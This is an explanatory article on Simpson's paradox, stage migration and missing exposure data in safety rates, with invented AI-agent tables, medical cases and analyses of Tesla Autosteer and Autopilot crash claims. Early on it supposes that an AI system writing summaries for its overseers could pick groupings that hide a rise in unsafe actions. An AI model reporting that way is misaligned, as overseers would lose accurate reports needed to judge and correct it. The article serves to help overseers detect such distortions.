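# Simpson's paradox and the choice of categories in AI safety reports

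## How regrouping the same data can reverse a safety trend

Simpson's paradox occurs when a comparison points one way across all cases and the opposite way inside every subgroup. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, a larger share of known cases died in Italy than in China, yet within every age group the share was larger in China. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), which gives this example, uses a slightly broader definition that includes associations that appear or vanish when a population is divided. Edward Simpson described the phenomenon in a 1951 paper, and Colin Blyth called it a paradox in 1972. Judea Pearl's *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013) traces similar effects back to Karl Pearson and colleagues in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903.

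Most safety figures for AI systems are rates, such as crashes per million miles, harmful answers per thousand prompts or unsafe actions per task, and Simpson's paradox arises in rates. The reporter is whoever turns the raw cases into such a figure. It may be a company, an agency, a researcher or an AI system that writes summaries for the people in charge of it. The overseer is whoever relies on the report to judge or control the system. The reporter makes several decisions about how to group the cases, and an overseer can't see those decisions from the final figure alone.

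Reporters often sort cases into groups, called strata, such as highway and city driving or routine and high-risk tasks. A breakdown is a full set of strata with the rate for each. The pooled rate is all events divided by all cases. The denominator of a rate is its exposure, such as miles driven, runs, or tasks attempted. The mix is the share of cases in each stratum. A reversal, in the strict sense, occurs when one side of a comparison has the higher pooled rate but the lower rate in every stratum.

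### How a pooled rate can fall while its parts rise

This example uses invented numbers. An AI agent does office and server work, and a company counts the tasks in which the agent took an unsafe action.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 27 of 1,800 (1.5%) |
| High-risk tasks | 90 of 1,000 (9.0%) | 20 of 200 (10.0%) |
| All tasks (pooled rate) | 100 of 2,000 (5.0%) | 47 of 2,000 (2.35%) |

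The agent got worse at routine tasks and worse at high-risk tasks, and its pooled rate more than halved. This is a full reversal. The arithmetic behind it is short, because a pooled rate is an average of the stratum rates, with the mix as weights:

pooled rate = (routine share × routine rate) + (high-risk share × high-risk rate)

First quarter: 0.5 × 1.0% + 0.5 × 9.0% = 5.0%

Second quarter: 0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 10.0% = 2.35%

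The high-risk share fell from a half to a tenth. A high-risk task is between six and nine times as dangerous as a routine one in these data, so the shift outweighed the rise in both stratum rates. A smaller shift would also have been enough. With the second quarter's stratum rates, the pooled rate is below 5.0 percent whenever the high-risk share is below about 41 percent.

A reversal can occur only if the mix of tasks differs between the two periods. If the mix is the same, each stratum has the same weight in both periods, so the average must rise when every stratum rate rises. Had half of the second quarter's tasks been high-risk, its pooled rate would have been 5.75 percent. This is a standardised rate, meaning the rate a system would show under a fixed, stated mix. The ranges of stratum rates must also overlap. A pooled rate always lies between its lowest and highest stratum rates, so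 if even the safest stratum of the second quarter had been worse than the most dangerous stratum of the first, no mix could have made the second quarter look better. In the example, the stratum rates run from 1.0 to 9.0 percent in the first quarter and from 1.5 to 10.0 percent in the second, an almost complete overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whenever the ranges overlap, some choice of group sizes will produce a reversal from the same stratum rates. Safety data probably meet this condition most of the time, since the kind of task tends to affect risk more than the version of the system that handles it.

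*Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* (Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan, 2024) generated ten million random tables of three yes-or-no variables and found a reversal in about 4.3 percent of them. Earlier estimates, which drew the random tables from other distributions, were about 1.7 and 2.7 percent. I would not rely on any of these figures for real reports, because companies do not draw their tables at random, and a reporter can usually split the same data by dozens of variables, each of which is another chance of a reversal.

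Chance can also produce a reversal. If the invented table were a real sample, it would be weaker evidence than it appears. Had the agent taken 18 unsafe actions on the second quarter's 200 high-risk tasks instead of 20, the high-risk rate would have been the same in both quarters. Chance could also explain the rise in the routine rate, but not plausibly the fall in the pooled rate. Splitting the data leaves fewer tasks in each category, so the category rates vary more by chance. The discussion below treats the rates as exact for the sake of argument.

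Much of what people call Simpson's paradox falls short of a reversal. In Simpson's own medical example, pooling men and women hides a difference between treated and untreated patients but does not reverse it. Half of the treated patients recovered, and so did half of the untreated ones. Among men, however, the recovery rate was about 61 percent with treatment and 57 percent without it, and among women it was about 44 percent with treatment and 40 percent without it.

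*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a language model to show less of one social bias makes it worse on others. The pooled analysis found no spillover. When the researchers analyzed ambiguous contexts separately, they found that performance there got significantly worse for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. They present this as Simpson's paradox, but under the strict definition it is a hidden effect, because the pooled data showed no trend that could reverse.

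Benchmark scores (a model's results on a standard set of test questions) have a milder form of the same weakness. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measured how evenly performance spreads over subject areas in 19 language-model benchmarks. Where performance was uneven, removing questions from the overrepresented areas changed the pooled score substantially. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared pairs of models whose overall scores were nearly equal, a median of 1.24 percentage points apart, and found median gaps of 4.5 to 5 points category by category. Neither case involves a reversal, but a benchmark's builder sets the weight of each category by deciding how many questions of each kind to include, and a model's overall score depends partly on those weights.

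### Moving a boundary

So far the strata have been fixed while cases shifted between them. A reporter can also move the category boundary, which is the rule for assigning a case to a stratum or for counting it at all.

Suppose the 1,000 routine tasks in the first quarter consisted of 800 simple tasks, with 4 unsafe actions, and 200 medium tasks, with 6. The company now decides to group the medium tasks with the high-risk ones.

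| First quarter | Old boundary | New boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 4 of 800 (0.5%) |
| High-risk | 90 of 1,000 (9.0%) | 96 of 1,200 (8.0%) |
| All tasks | 100 of 2,000 (5.0%) | 100 of 2,000 (5.0%) |

Both strata look safer, although every task ended exactly as it did before. This happens because the medium tasks' rate, 3.0 percent, is worse than the routine average and better than the high-risk average. Removing them from the routine stratum improves its rate, and adding them to the high-risk stratum improves that rate too. The same thing happens whenever a group whose rate lies between the averages of two strata moves from the safer stratum to the more dangerous one. Moving it the other way makes both strata look worse. The pooled rate does not change, so this is not a reversal, but the breakdown shows an improvement that did not happen.

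Since 1985, physicians have called this stage migration, or the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the American humorist who joked that people moving from Oklahoma to California raised the average IQ of both places. *The Will Rogers Phenomenon* (Feinstein, Sosin and Wells, 1985) compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. Six-month survival was higher for the later patients in each of the three main stages. But new kinds of imaging had revealed silent metastases that doctors in the 1950s would have missed, so some patients who would once have been classed as "good" stage were now classed as "bad" stage. These patients had a worse outlook than the rest of the good stage and a better one than the rest of the bad stage, so moving them raised the survival rate of both. When everyone was sorted by symptoms, which the new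 imaging did not affect, the two groups had similar survival.

Unlike the invented case, *The Will Rogers phenomenon* also records higher survival for the later patients as a whole, which relabelling cannot produce. The paper points to a second artefact, a "zero-time shift" in favour of the later patients, meaning that their survival was in effect measured from a more favourable starting point.

Moving cases between strata leaves the total unchanged, so a change in the total must have some other source. *Will Rogers revisited*, a study of 3,592 patients with colorectal cancer, uses this test to examine why patients live longer when pathologists examine more lymph nodes. Stage migration would predict longer survival within each stage, but the study also found it in the whole population, so other explanations had to be considered. This test fails when a boundary determines whether a case counts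 at all, because dropping cases also changes the total.

Nobody in these cancer studies was trying to make the results look better. In *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?*, Androutsopoulou, Zotos and colleagues (2026) discuss an American accreditation rule that requires surgeons to have lymph nodes from several sites examined after they remove a lung tumour. More thorough examination finds more hidden disease, which moves patients to a worse stage and raises the survival figures for both the stage they leave and the one they join. The researchers call this the expected consequence of the practice the rule measures, and warn that it will produce the association people then cite in the rule's favour. An AI developer that improves its detector for risky requests could likewise make the figures in its own breakdown look better without intending to.

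The boundary between categories can shift even when the written rule stays the same. *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, a review of evidence on mild prostate abnormalities, lists a study in which a specialist re-read biopsies from 1990–1992 about a decade later, using the same slides. The specialist gave a higher score to 171 of the 454 biopsies that had first received a Gleason score of 6 (a grade for how abnormal the tissue looks). Where human or automated graders decide which tasks are "high-risk", a new set of graders could shift the boundary in a similar way.

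When category boundaries drift and the total also changes, the trend within every category can be the opposite of the overall trend. This happened with the SAT, the American college admission test. Between 1992 and 2002 the average verbal score rose from 501 to 516, but it fell within each group of students whose school average was A+, A, A−, B or C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to grade inflation. The share of students with some kind of A rose from 31 to 41 percent, so each grade lost its best students to the grade above and gained weaker ones from the grade below. This shift made every group look worse, and someone who trusted the breakdown over the total would have concluded that students were becoming less able.

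### What the reporter decides

Anyone who publishes a breakdown chooses which variable to split on, where to put the boundaries, and what to pool within them. The agent example split the data by type of task, but it could have used customer, language or length of run. To illustrate the other two choices, suppose the second quarter's 1,800 routine tasks consist of 1,500 simple ones with 12 unsafe actions and 300 medium ones with 15. In the finest breakdown, the rate of unsafe actions rose in every category: from 0.5 to 0.8 percent for simple tasks, from 3.0 to 5.0 percent for medium tasks, and from 9.0 to 10.0 percent for high-risk tasks. Here is what the company could publish.

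| Treatment of the medium tasks | Routine | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine in both quarters | 1.0% → 1.5% | 9.0% → 10.0% |
| High-risk in both quarters | 0.5% → 0.8% | 8.0% → 7.0% |
| Routine in the first quarter, high-risk in the second | 1.0% → 0.8% | 9.0% → 7.0% |

Without strata, the report would show a single rate falling from 5.0 to 2.35 percent. So the same 4,000 tasks can produce one report in which every figure got worse, one with mixed results, and two in which every figure improved.

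Counting medium tasks as routine in one quarter and high-risk in the next compares unlike things, and a careful overseer who knew about it would object. Counting them as high-risk in both quarters is harder to fault, because it is consistent and arguably cautious. But the high-risk rate then falls from 8.0 to 7.0 percent, even though the rates for medium tasks and for the other tasks in that stratum both rose, because medium tasks grew from a sixth of the stratum to three-fifths. Every stratum rate pools the groups inside that stratum, so a reversal can occur within a stratum even when the breakdown looks reasonable.

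### When to split and when to pool

A finer breakdown of the data can also mislead. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tests language models on a story of this kind. Department A of a university admits a smaller fraction of its applicants than Department B overall, but a larger fraction within both the science pool and the humanities pool. The test counts an answer as correct if it refuses to infer from the overall rate that Department A is less fair and asks for comparisons within "relevant strata". That standard seems right for this story, but it can be hard to decide which strata are relevant, as two histories of the AI agent show.

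In one history, routine tasks went from half of the total to nine-tenths because a large customer with clerical work signed up in the spring, not because of anything the agent did. The pooled rate fell because of the new customer, so an overseer who wants to know whether the agent has become more dangerous should compare routine tasks and high-risk tasks separately. Those comparisons show that it has become more dangerous. Lung surgery has a comparable problem. Androutsopoulou and colleagues cite a series in which surgeons met the lymph-node rule in 51.6 percent of operations that removed a whole lobe and in 17.1 percent of those that cut out a small wedge. A hospital's overall figure therefore depends on which operations it does, and they want hospitals to report compliance separately for each type.

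In the other history, customers sent the same 2,000 tasks in both quarters, and the developer shipped an update in between. The old version did 1,000 of the tasks with direct access to live systems, which made them high-risk. The new version did 800 of those in a sealed-off copy, where they counted as routine. These 800 tasks led to 70 of the 90 unsafe actions from high-risk tasks before the update, and to 17 unsafe actions after it. The other 200 high-risk tasks led to 20 unsafe actions in each quarter, and the 1,000 tasks that were routine all along led to 10. The second quarter therefore had 27 unsafe actions in 1,800 routine tasks and 20 in 200 high-risk ones, as in the original table.

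The update made 800 jobs much safer and made no kind of job more dangerous. Both stratum rates still rose, because the 800 jobs moved into the routine stratum with a rate of 2.1 percent, above the average there, and left the most dangerous jobs behind in the high-risk stratum. This is stage migration again, but here the system itself moved the jobs. The update's real effect is the fall in the pooled rate from 5.0 to 2.35 percent, so an overseer who insisted on judging it by the stratum rates would reject a good update.

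The table is consistent with both of these histories. Pearl makes the same point with a table of 80 patients, in which 50 percent recover with a drug and 40 percent without it. Among men, however, 60 percent recover with the drug and 70 percent without it, and among women, 20 percent recover with it and 30 percent without. The drug does not change a patient's sex, and men both recovered more often and took the drug more often, so the split figures are the right ones and the drug does harm. If the same numbers instead divided patients by their blood pressure after treatment, which the drug does affect, the combined figures would be the right ones and the drug would help. Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick had shown in 1981 that identical data can call for opposite readings, and Pearl added a rule for telling which reading applies.

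The rule starts from a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Routes that follow the arrows forward from the change under study (a drug, a software update) to the outcome carry the change's real effect. Other routes begin with an arrow pointing into the change. Pearl calls these back doors, and they carry correlation that the change did not cause, as when a patient's sex influences both who takes the drug and who recovers. The data can be split by a variable if doing so closes the back doors and the variable is not a consequence of the change. In the agent's second history, the type of task fails this test because the change being studied, the update, helped to determine it.

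Pearl also proves a theorem that explains why reversals seem impossible. An action that makes an event more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely in the whole population, provided that the action does not change the relative sizes of the subgroups. People apply the theorem instinctively and overlook this condition. A drug cannot change the ratio of men to women, so a drug that harms both cannot help people overall. The condition may not hold for an update, because it can easily change the ratio of high-risk to routine tasks.

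The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the proviso with contraceptive pills. The pill promotes blood clots through a chemical in the blood, and it also prevents pregnancy, which is itself a cause of clots. Someone who wants the pill's net effect should not split women into pregnant and not pregnant, because the split removes the protective part. Someone who asks only about the chemical route does need the split. Overseers can have both sorts of question. Whether the update made deployment safer is a question about the net effect. How the agent behaves when it still touches live systems is a question about one stratum, and there the answer is 10 unsafe actions per hundred tasks, whatever happened to the average. (Analysts can also divide a change in a pooled rate into a part due to the mix and a part due to the stratum rates, though the division does not reveal what caused the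 mix to change.)

Pearl shows that splitting the data on a variable can mislead even if that variable was settled before the change. If two hidden factors, one tied to the change and the other to the outcome, both influence the variable, splitting on it creates a correlation where there was none. Two fair coin flips, for example, are independent, but once you know that at least one coin landed tails, knowing how one landed changes the odds for the other. Splitting on a variable that depends on the outcome can cause similar problems. Adding more strata also doesn't bring the analyst steadily closer to the truth. Pearl constructs a diagram with five extra variables in which the answer can flip each time the analyst adds another one. In a milder example, students who smoke get higher grades overall, lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again within every group of the same age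 and parental income.

Real deployments will often mix the two histories, with a new customer and an update in the same quarter. Neither the pooled rate nor the breakdown by task type then gives the update's effect. A better variable may exist, though. The company could sort jobs by what the customer asked for, which the update presumably did not influence, instead of by how the agent went about them. In the second history that breakdown shows no change for the requests the old version handled as routine, 10 of 1,000 in both quarters, and a fall from 90 to 37 of 1,000 for the rest, which is what happened. The company could also send incoming jobs at random to the old and the new version. Random assignment gives both versions roughly the same mix of requests, and with equal mixes the difference between two rates cannot reverse. (The odds ratio, a measure common in medicine, can still behave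 oddly when pooled: the encyclopedia cites an example in which it is the same in every subgroup and half that size in the total.)

The philosopher Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues dispute parts of Pearl's account. They argue that the surprise has nothing to do with causes, because people are just as surprised when the proportions of red and blue marbles in two bags reverse after someone combines the bags. In their survey, only 12 percent of university students recognized that an ordering that holds in every subgroup may not hold for the total. Their disagreement with Pearl is about why people go wrong, and they admit they offer no general rule for what to do about it.

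A more relevant objection comes from Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan, who doubt that the standard diagrams fit even the textbook cases. A patient's sex need not influence who gets a treatment, and a hidden common cause may explain all the correlations. They show that if the hidden cause and the other variables each have only two values, the split figures give the right direction. If the hidden cause has three or more values, either the split or the pooled figures can be correct, depending on that cause. They agree with Pearl that the pooled figure should be used when the grouping variable is an effect of the thing under study. So for the agent's quarterly figures, an overseer first needs to find out why there were 800 fewer high-risk tasks.

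## The claimed 40 percent fall in Tesla crashes after Autosteer

In the invented example of the AI agent, every task counted towards a denominator. Real exposure data often have gaps, and one such gap led to a widely quoted claim about Tesla cars.

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The car was running on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system whose Autosteer component keeps the car in its lane. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without identifying a defect. In its closing document, *ODI Resume* (2017), the agency also compared crash rates before and after Tesla installed Autosteer, and stated that the rate "dropped by almost 40 percent".

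Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted the finding the same day. According to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2018), Tesla cited it again in March 2018, after another driver died in a crash while using Autopilot.

### The calculation and the lawsuit

NHTSA counted crashes severe enough to set off an airbag, and used miles driven as the exposure. The data covered 43,781 cars from model years 2014 to 2016. Some had Autosteer when they were sold, and others received it later through a software update. For each period, the agency added up the crashes and divided by the miles:

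Before installation: 86 crashes ÷ 64.8 million miles = 1.33 crashes per million miles

After installation: 192 crashes ÷ 235.9 million miles = 0.81 crashes per million miles

That is a fall of 39 percent. The agency published the two rates in a chart, but not the crash counts and mileage used to calculate them, so nobody outside the agency could check the division or work out a margin of error. According to a footnote, the rates covered all miles driven, not only those with Autopilot in use.

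Randy Whitfield, who runs a small statistics company in Maryland called Quality Control Systems, asked for the data in February 2017 under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that gives the public access to federal records. He sued in June, and in July NHTSA told him that it had refused the request because disclosure could harm Tesla's competitive position. The agency also argued that the law protected its internal deliberations, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims*, an account by an advocacy firm whose founder often works with Whitfield. In September 2018 the judge ruled for neither side, but she doubted both arguments and described the agency's method as a "straightforward mathematical calculation". NHTSA released the data that November, 641 days after the request. (Access to such records is still in dispute. Mealey's *Partial Judgment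 Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) describes a ruling that lets NHTSA withhold Tesla's crash narratives and software version data.)

Whitfield's company, Quality Control Systems Corp., published its replication, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, in February 2019. It confirmed the two rates from the spreadsheet but found a problem with the mileage data used to calculate them.

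### How missing miles raise the earlier rate

An analyst needs the odometer reading at installation to divide a car's miles into "before" and "after". NHTSA asked Tesla for it, but Tesla supplied the last reading before installation and the next one after it. These show the installation point only if they match. Otherwise, the miles between them could belong to either period, and NHTSA counted them in neither. For many cars the earlier reading was blank, so NHTSA counted no miles before installation but still counted any crashes in that period.

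To illustrate the effect, suppose Autosteer makes no difference and a fleet crashes once per million miles both before and after it was installed, but the records are missing 24 million of the miles driven before installation.

| | Before installation | After installation |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 60 | 100 |
| Miles driven | 60 million | 100 million |
| True rate per million miles | 1.00 | 1.00 |
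| Miles on record | 36 million | 100 million |
| Calculated rate per million miles | 1.67 | 1.00 |

The calculated rate falls by 40 percent although nothing about the driving changed. When the true rate is constant and only earlier miles are missing, the apparent fall equals the missing share of those miles, here 24 million of 60 million. If more of that data had been missing, the apparent improvement would have been larger. Quality Control Systems makes the same point about NHTSA's figure.

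The real data fall into four main groups, based on what Tesla recorded about the installation of Autosteer. The counts come from the replication, and the rates per million miles in brackets are calculated from those counts.

| Installation mileage | Cars | Crashes and miles before | Crashes and miles after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 5,714 | 32 in 42.0 million (0.76) | 64 in 52.8 million (1.21) |
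| Somewhere between two readings | 8,881 | 36 in 22.7 million (1.59) | 45 in 63.2 million (0.71) |
| Only a later reading | 14,260 | 15 in 0 | 46 in 78.4 million (0.59) |
| No reading, treated as installed before sale | 14,791 | 3 in 0 | 32 in 41.5 million (0.77) |
| All cars, including 135 with other gaps | 43,781 | 86 in 64.8 million (1.33) | 192 in 235.9 million (0.81) |

Only the first group, 13 percent of the cars, has complete mileage for both periods, and its crash rate rose by 59 percent. In the second group the recorded rate fell by more than half. The last two groups have no earlier rate, because 15 crashes can't be divided by zero miles, but the pooled figure still included their 18 crashes, about a fifth of all the crashes before installation.

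The reversal is only partial. The pooled rate fell while the rate in the group with complete records rose, but the second group's rate also fell, and the last two groups cannot be compared. The cause is also different. In the AI agent example, the mix of tasks changed. Here the state of the records defines the groups, and in three of the four the earlier rate is either too high or undefined.

### How much of the fall survives

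The fall shrinks from 39 percent to 11 percent if the comparison uses only the first two groups, which have some recorded miles in each period. Together they had 68 crashes in 64.7 million miles before installation (1.05 per million) and 109 in 116.1 million miles after it (0.94 per million).

Even this smaller fall depends on miles that NHTSA left out. The replication puts the gap between the two readings in the second group at 2.6 times the group's recorded miles before installation, or roughly 58 million miles. If half of those miles belong to the earlier period, the combined crash rate for the two groups goes from about 0.73 to 0.75, practically no change. If all of them do, the rate rose by about 70 percent, and if none do, it fell by about 40 percent. The extremes are implausible, since Tesla would have had to install Autosteer at the same end of the gap on every car, but the data alone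 don't rule them out.

Quality Control Systems found that the missing miles were heavily concentrated among cars with the fewest recorded miles before installation. It infers from this that NHTSA undercounted the earlier period more than the later one. That seems likely, though we can't tell from a low last reading before installation how soon afterwards the software was installed. The third group has a larger gap in its mileage, because its cars had driven some distance before their first recorded reading and NHTSA assigned none of that distance to the earlier period.

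A rough independent estimate also puts Autosteer's effect near zero. It comes from Bishop (2019), *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. Bishop assumed that the true earlier rate for the whole fleet was about 0.90, the top of the plausible range for the cars with complete records. He used that rate to estimate how many earlier miles were missing, and subtracted them from the later total. This gave a later rate of 0.93, give or take 0.07, and he concluded that Autosteer made "little or no difference". His subtraction is probably too large, because NHTSA had left many of those miles out of both totals. Without the subtraction, the later rate is the agency's own 0.81, still not far from 0.90. The estimate's main weakness is the assumed earlier rate, which comes from cars that may not resemble the rest of the fleet.

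### Whether the 59 percent rise is real

The complete group is the only one in which missing miles can't distort the comparison, and its crash rate rose 59 percent after Autosteer was installed, compared with the claimed overall fall of 40 percent. Chance does not explain the rise very well. Bishop puts margins of 0.13 and 0.15 on the two rates, so the difference between them is a little over twice the margin on that difference. Quality Control Systems also ran a logistic regression, a method for estimating how a factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, and found that the odds of an airbag crash were 2.4 times as high after installation, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.57 to 3.8.

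But in the same regression, cars that had driven more miles in a period were less likely to have crashed, even though more driving should mean more chances to crash. The replication suggests that the mileage data may be inaccurate even for these cars, or that a crash may have kept a car off the road and so reduced its miles. In the second case, a consequence of crashing is partly counted as a cause, which makes the factor of 2.4 hard to trust. The simple rates avoid that particular problem.

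These cars may also differ from the rest. Hackaday's *Does Tesla's Autosteer Make Cars Less Safe* (2019), by a former government statistician, asks why Autosteer appears to do so much harm in cars that received it after sale and none in cars that came with it. The cars treated as factory-equipped crashed 0.77 times per million miles, almost exactly the rate of the complete group before installation. Owners who got the software as an update might have driven less cautiously or experimented with the new feature, or the early versions may have been buggy. With the factory-equipped cars added to the later period, the crash rate rises less, by about a third on the replication's counts (Hackaday gives 37 percent).

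Another problem is that NHTSA's data covered only cars that eventually had Autopilot. If a car was wrecked before it could receive the software, its crash would not be in the spreadsheet. Of the 86 cars with an airbag crash before installation, 83 went on to accumulate miles after the software was installed. A crash that destroyed a car after installation could still count. The missing earlier crashes would make the rate before installation too low and exaggerate any rise.

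Other safety features bias the comparison in the opposite direction, making Autosteer look more effective. Automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning were introduced on these cars before Autosteer, so some of the early miles had no such protection while the later ones did. NHTSA's closing document cites research by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that automatic braking reduces rear-end crashes by 40 percent. Niedermeyer (2019), in *NHTSA’s Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked*, had questioned the Autosteer claim for this reason before anyone outside had the data. Neither the agency nor the replication separated the effects of these features from those of Autosteer. Quality Control Systems suggests that NHTSA could have asked for data on cars of the same models and years that never had Autopilot, which would have shown how crash rates changed without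 it.

Even with complete records, the comparison would have counted a driver who never used Autosteer the same as one who used it every day. NHTSA (2016) had asked Tesla for each car's mileage with Autosteer switched on, but the published comparison did not use those figures. The best outside evidence that the replication mentions is mixed. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which studies insurance claims, found 13 percent fewer collision claims for cars with Autopilot enabled, but no statistically significant effect on injury claims or on claims for damage to other people's property.

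The replication is therefore a good reason to drop the 40 percent claim, but a much weaker reason to believe that Autosteer caused more crashes. Quality Control Systems itself says that cars in service both before and after installation are not necessarily the best basis for judging risk.

### The replies, and the question of intent

NHTSA had already backed away from the figure before it released the data. In May 2018, Insurance Journal reported that the agency called its analysis a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology". The agency said it had only wanted to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more, which might have called for further investigation. That is a reasonable purpose for a quick check, but it makes the error more serious, because an inflated earlier rate can hide an increase in crashes. When the replication came out, the agency said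 it was reviewing the work "with interest" and would comment as appropriate.

Tesla replied, in a statement that Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit* prints in full, that the replication had dismissed all but 5,714 of the 43,781 cars and covered only about 0.5 percent of the miles Tesla cars had driven by 2019. The company also pointed to its own quarterly crash rates, which have separate problems involving road type. Whitfield answered that he had accounted for every car and "dismissed nothing". But he based his 59 percent figure on the 5,714 cars alone, so Tesla's objection has some force against that figure. The objection doesn't support the 40 percent figure, because that depended on counting crashes without counting the miles in which they happened, and adding miles driven after 2016 doesn't correct that error.

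Electrek's *Claim that Tesla’s crash rate dropped with Autopilot contested, Tesla responds* sided with Tesla because most of the data appeared to support NHTSA. In a sense they did, but the groups that supported NHTSA's finding were the ones with missing mileage data.

NHTSA mishandled missing data, but the record doesn't establish that anyone meant to flatter Tesla, and some details look more like carelessness. The agency wrote in a footnote that about a third of the cars had been driven before Autosteer was installed. That matches the 14,639 cars for which it had counted earlier miles, but odometer readings show that 28,904 had been driven before installation. NHTSA apparently treated blanks as zeros and published the result as a fact about the fleet. For eleven cars, it also subtracted an odometer reading from a missing one and recorded negative miles after installation, a tiny error that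 worked against Tesla.

There are also reasons for suspicion. Every large error made the fall look bigger, the crashes with zero miles were visible in the spreadsheet, and NHTSA resisted disclosure for well over a year. Niedermeyer raises the possibility of collusion but says that only answers from NHTSA could settle whether the cause was collusion or incompetence. NHTSA's resistance in court also fits the reason it gave, concern for Tesla's trade secrets. Tesla may have explained why it sent two readings instead of the one NHTSA wanted, but parts of the public copy of its response are blacked out.

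## Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving crash rates by type of road

NHTSA's Autosteer comparison failed because mileage data were missing. Tesla's own crash figures have less of this problem, since the cars' computers log both miles and crashes, but they compare driving on different mixes of roads. Starting in the third quarter of 2018, Tesla published the average distance its cars drove between crashes with and without Autopilot on, pooling all types of road. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

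The published numbers look spectacular. InsideEVs' *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts* gives the figures for the third quarter of 2024: one crash per 7.08 million Autopilot miles, against a US average of one per 670,000. That is a factor of more than ten. A year later, Hareyan reported 6.36 million and 702,000, a factor of nine. (Miles per crash is the crash rate turned upside down, so a larger number is safer.)

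### What highway miles contribute on their own

Suppose Autopilot had no effect on safety at all. In the data used by Noah Goodall, a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, 93 percent of Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with 30 percent of the miles that people drove themselves in the same cars. American drivers in general crashed about twice as often per mile off the freeway as on it (2.01 times). If the freeway crash rate is 1, the pooled rates are:

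Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07

Manual driving: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

Because of the difference in road mix, a system that did nothing would appear to prevent 37 percent of crashes. Tesla's reports for July 2018 to March 2021 showed Autopilot with a crash rate 43 percent lower, on average, than manual driving with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. The road mix alone would produce most of that gap.

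### Goodall's adjustment

Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, adjusted Tesla's quarterly crash rates for road type. Tesla had published only the ratio of crashes to miles, without the counts of either, so he needed other sources. He took the share of driving on each type of road from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that had recorded 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, over 323,384 miles. He took the relative danger of the roads from a federal project that filmed about 3,500 drivers in their own cars between 2012 and 2014. After he reweighted that sample to match the ages of American drivers, the rates were 386 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 elsewhere.

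For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's figures give 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 48.8 without it. Goodall assumed that Teslas in both modes also crash 2.01 times as often off the freeway as on it. Since 93 percent of Autopilot miles were on freeways, this assumption implies an Autopilot rate of about 22 on freeways and 45 elsewhere. He then reweighted the rates for both modes to match the filmed drivers, who did 28 percent of their driving on freeways. This raised the Autopilot rate to 38.6, but the manual rate only to 49.5, because manual driving already had a similar mix of roads. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter fell from 51 to 22 percent.

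Over all eleven quarters, the adjustment reduced Autopilot's average advantage from 43 to 10 percent. This is shrinkage, since Autopilot still has the lower crash rate. In the second and fourth quarters of 2019, however, Autopilot has the higher adjusted rate, by 7 and 9 percent. Because Goodall applied the same ratio to both modes, Autopilot's rate in those quarters must also be higher on both types of road, which would be a full reversal. But he inferred the rates for each type of road from an assumption, and slightly different inputs could easily eliminate differences of that size.

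The 10 percent figure is sensitive to the ratio of 2.01. If the true ratio were about 2.3, the average advantage would be zero. Goodall counted both severe crashes and those serious enough for a police report, because Tesla said its count covered nearly any crash above about 12 miles per hour. If only severe crashes are counted, the ratio is 1.83 and the advantage would be about 15 percent. If only airbag crashes are counted, freeways are no safer in the filmed data (29 crashes per 100 million miles against 26 elsewhere), so the adjustment would leave the full 43 percent advantage. That last result is weak because the whole project recorded only about nine airbag crashes, but airbag crashes are close to what Tesla says it counts.

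The figures for the mix of roads are better supported. The recordings date from early 2018 and come largely from the Boston area, and Goodall had to treat every road with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour or more as a freeway, but studies of similar systems found much the same pattern. Drivers of one Cadillac model, for example, did 99 percent of their hands-free miles on freeways. In an earlier attempt at the same correction, published in Forbes in 2020, Brad Templeton also found that most of Autopilot's advantage disappeared. He used deaths to measure the danger of each type of road, which Goodall notes probably makes freeways look worse than they are for crashes in general, because high-speed impacts are more often fatal.

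Some of the remaining 10 percent may also be due to when drivers use Autopilot on a freeway trip. Drivers often switch it off at riskier moments, to change lanes or exit, and some driver aids do not work in rain or snow.

Goodall also adjusted for age. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, nearly half were between 55 and 74, compared with 27 percent of licensed US drivers. Fewer than 1 percent were under 25, compared with 12 percent of licensed drivers. Adjusting for this difference raises Tesla's crash rate by about 11 percent. Goodall had no separate ages for Autopilot and manual driving, so both rates rise by the same percentage and the relative gap between them doesn't change. The age adjustment therefore matters only when comparing Teslas with other cars.

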